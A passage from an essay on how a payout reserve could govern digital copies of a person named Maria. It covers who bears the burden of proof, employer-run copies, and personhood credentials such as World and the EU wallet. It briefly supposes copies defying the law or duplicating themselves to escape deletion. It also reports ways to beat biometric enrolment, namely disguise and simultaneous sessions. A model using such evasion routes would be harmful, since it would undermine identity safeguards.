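In *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on how to prove this. Laurence Terrazas, a citizen of both the United States and Mexico from birth, was a 22-year-old student in Monterrey when he signed a form swearing allegiance to Mexico and renouncing his US citizenship. The government argued that it had to prove only that he had taken the oath voluntarily. The Court ruled that the government also had to prove he had meant to give up his citizenship, but only that this was more likely than not. It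 also let courts presume that he had acted voluntarily unless he proved otherwise.

A reserve could divide the burden of proof in several ways.

| Rule | Administrators must prove | Maria can keep her share by proving | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A copy exists | Nothing | Every victim of theft or coercion loses the share |
| Voluntary acts, burden on Maria | A copy exists | That she didn't authorise it, or did so under duress | Victims without evidence lose the share |
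| Voluntary acts, burden on administrators | A copy exists and she authorised it | That she acted under duress | Some people who arranged a fake theft keep the share |

The last arrangement seems fairest. A thief can run Maria's scan on another continent without her knowledge, and she would struggle to prove that she had never agreed to it, whereas officials can demand records from clinics and hardware owners. Once they have shown that she authorised the copy in person, it is reasonable to presume that she did so freely, as with someone who signs an oath in person, and to ask her for evidence of duress.

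The reserve shouldn't adopt the citizenship rule on intent, though. Hardly anyone who copied themselves would intend to lose their share, so administrators could almost never prove that intent. It should be enough that Maria knew she would lose her share by copying herself.

Protecting victims in this way means that a larger fine is needed for deterrence. If officials find one copy in five but can prove authorisation in only half of those cases, the chance of a penalty is one in ten, and the necessary fine under the lose rule rises from 4,000 to 9,000 units. Some people would also leave a scan with a friend and report it stolen. Requiring people to store scans securely and report missing ones promptly would make this harder. Those who were careless would pay a modest fine instead of losing the share.

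The copy could be a useful witness because it remembers everything up to the scan, including any threats and whether Maria had agreed to more than a backup. But it may want to protect her income, and a thief could have altered its memories, so its testimony would need support from other evidence.

### Employers and copies of copies

An employer might pay for Maria's scan in return for the right to run copies of her. Suppose it runs 99 copies, each earning 9 units a year more than it costs to run. The employer gains 891 units a year, while Maria loses 1,000 under the lose rule or 990 under the split rule. Limiting either rule to voluntary copying may not help her, because she signed the contract.

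The law could require each contract to state the number of copies and how long they will run, so that consenting to one copy doesn't mean consenting to a thousand. It could also make the employer post the bonds and compensate Maria for what she loses from the reserve. In this example, the employer would lose money and so wouldn't make the copies. Maria's signature also couldn't commit the copies to the job. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, and a copy of Maria could.

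A copy can also make copies without asking anyone. Dividing the share by branch, as described earlier, protects Maria's income under the split rule, but somebody still has to provide for the new minds. If the copy has to post the 50-unit bond itself and saves 9 units a year, it needs between five and six years to save enough. A branch in which each member saved for its own duplicate would take about that long to double, compared with about three hours in the earlier example of unrestricted copying.

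A copy that ignored the law might have little money for officials to take. Bostrom and Shulman note that personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group. They suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds. If the law punished only the copy who broke it, Maria's line could have one copy make all the others and accept the blame.

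This doesn't justify holding Maria responsible for everything her copies do. If a copy starts duplicating itself an hour after the scan, it is probably carrying out a plan she already had, and officials could reasonably ask her to explain. If it does so after ten years of living separately, the decision looks like its own. If a stolen copy duplicates itself to escape deletion, officials have no reason to penalise her.

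### Personhood credentials

Some existing systems let people prove online that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (2024) sets two requirements for such systems. An issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and websites must not be able to link a holder's activities on different services. DiResta, who contributed to the proposal, distinguishes such a credential from a digital ID, which shows which legal person someone is.

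The best-known private issuer is World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It scans a person's iris, turns the image into a code and checks that nobody has enrolled with that code before. By the company's own count, about 17.9 million people had signed up (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). At least ten countries have banned or investigated World over privacy and data concerns (Snow, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, 2026). In October it launched tools for banks (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

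The European Union plans to give residents a digital wallet for official documents. Its 27 member states must deliver one by December 24, 2026, but only three had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said this week that practically no country would meet the deadline.

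*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how such a wallet could supply anonymous tokens, each of which would let a website confirm that a person vouches for a visitor. The tokens would not yet enforce a limit per person, because the current wallet design lets a user delete one pseudonym and get another.

Biometric checks can also fail. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested face recognition on people who deliberately changed their appearance, and 1.8% of their attempts to enrol again succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 60% chance of getting a second credential, so limits on attempts matter. A person could also open two enrolment sessions at once and pass both, because neither check would include the other enrolment. The BioBind protocol prevents this by rejecting a session if the list of enrolled people has changed since the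 check.

Even a perfect system of this kind would not show whether Maria had copies. It compares her body or documents with those of people already enrolled, and copying her mind doesn't change her iris. A digital copy has no iris to scan, and doesn't need one if Maria lends it her credential. In Porcelli's design, a website can't tell whether a token's holder is using it, has delegated it to a program or has rented it out. An iris check might catch one kind of copy, the cell-for-cell biological duplicate imagined earlier, whom World would probably turn away as already enrolled.

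World also lets a verified person register many AI agents under one ID, which would show that a thousand agents belonged to Maria. This is the closest thing we have to a register of lines. But it covers only the agents she chooses to declare, and it doesn't show which are copies and which are ordinary assistants. Privacy protections make it harder to build a fuller register. Porcelli's tokens are designed to prevent anyone from connecting a person's visits to different sites, so that, in his words, "there is no census".

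These credentials are therefore much more useful for the keep rule than for the others. Under that rule, administrators need to know only that each recipient is a distinct, living human. A fresh face scan before each payment, like the one BioBind uses at login, could also stop a copy from collecting Maria's share after her death. The split and lose rules require administrators to know about her copies, which no credential can reveal.

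Even under the keep rule, people would need another way to prove who they are. DiResta notes that failures in Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, have reportedly prevented eligible people from getting food rations.
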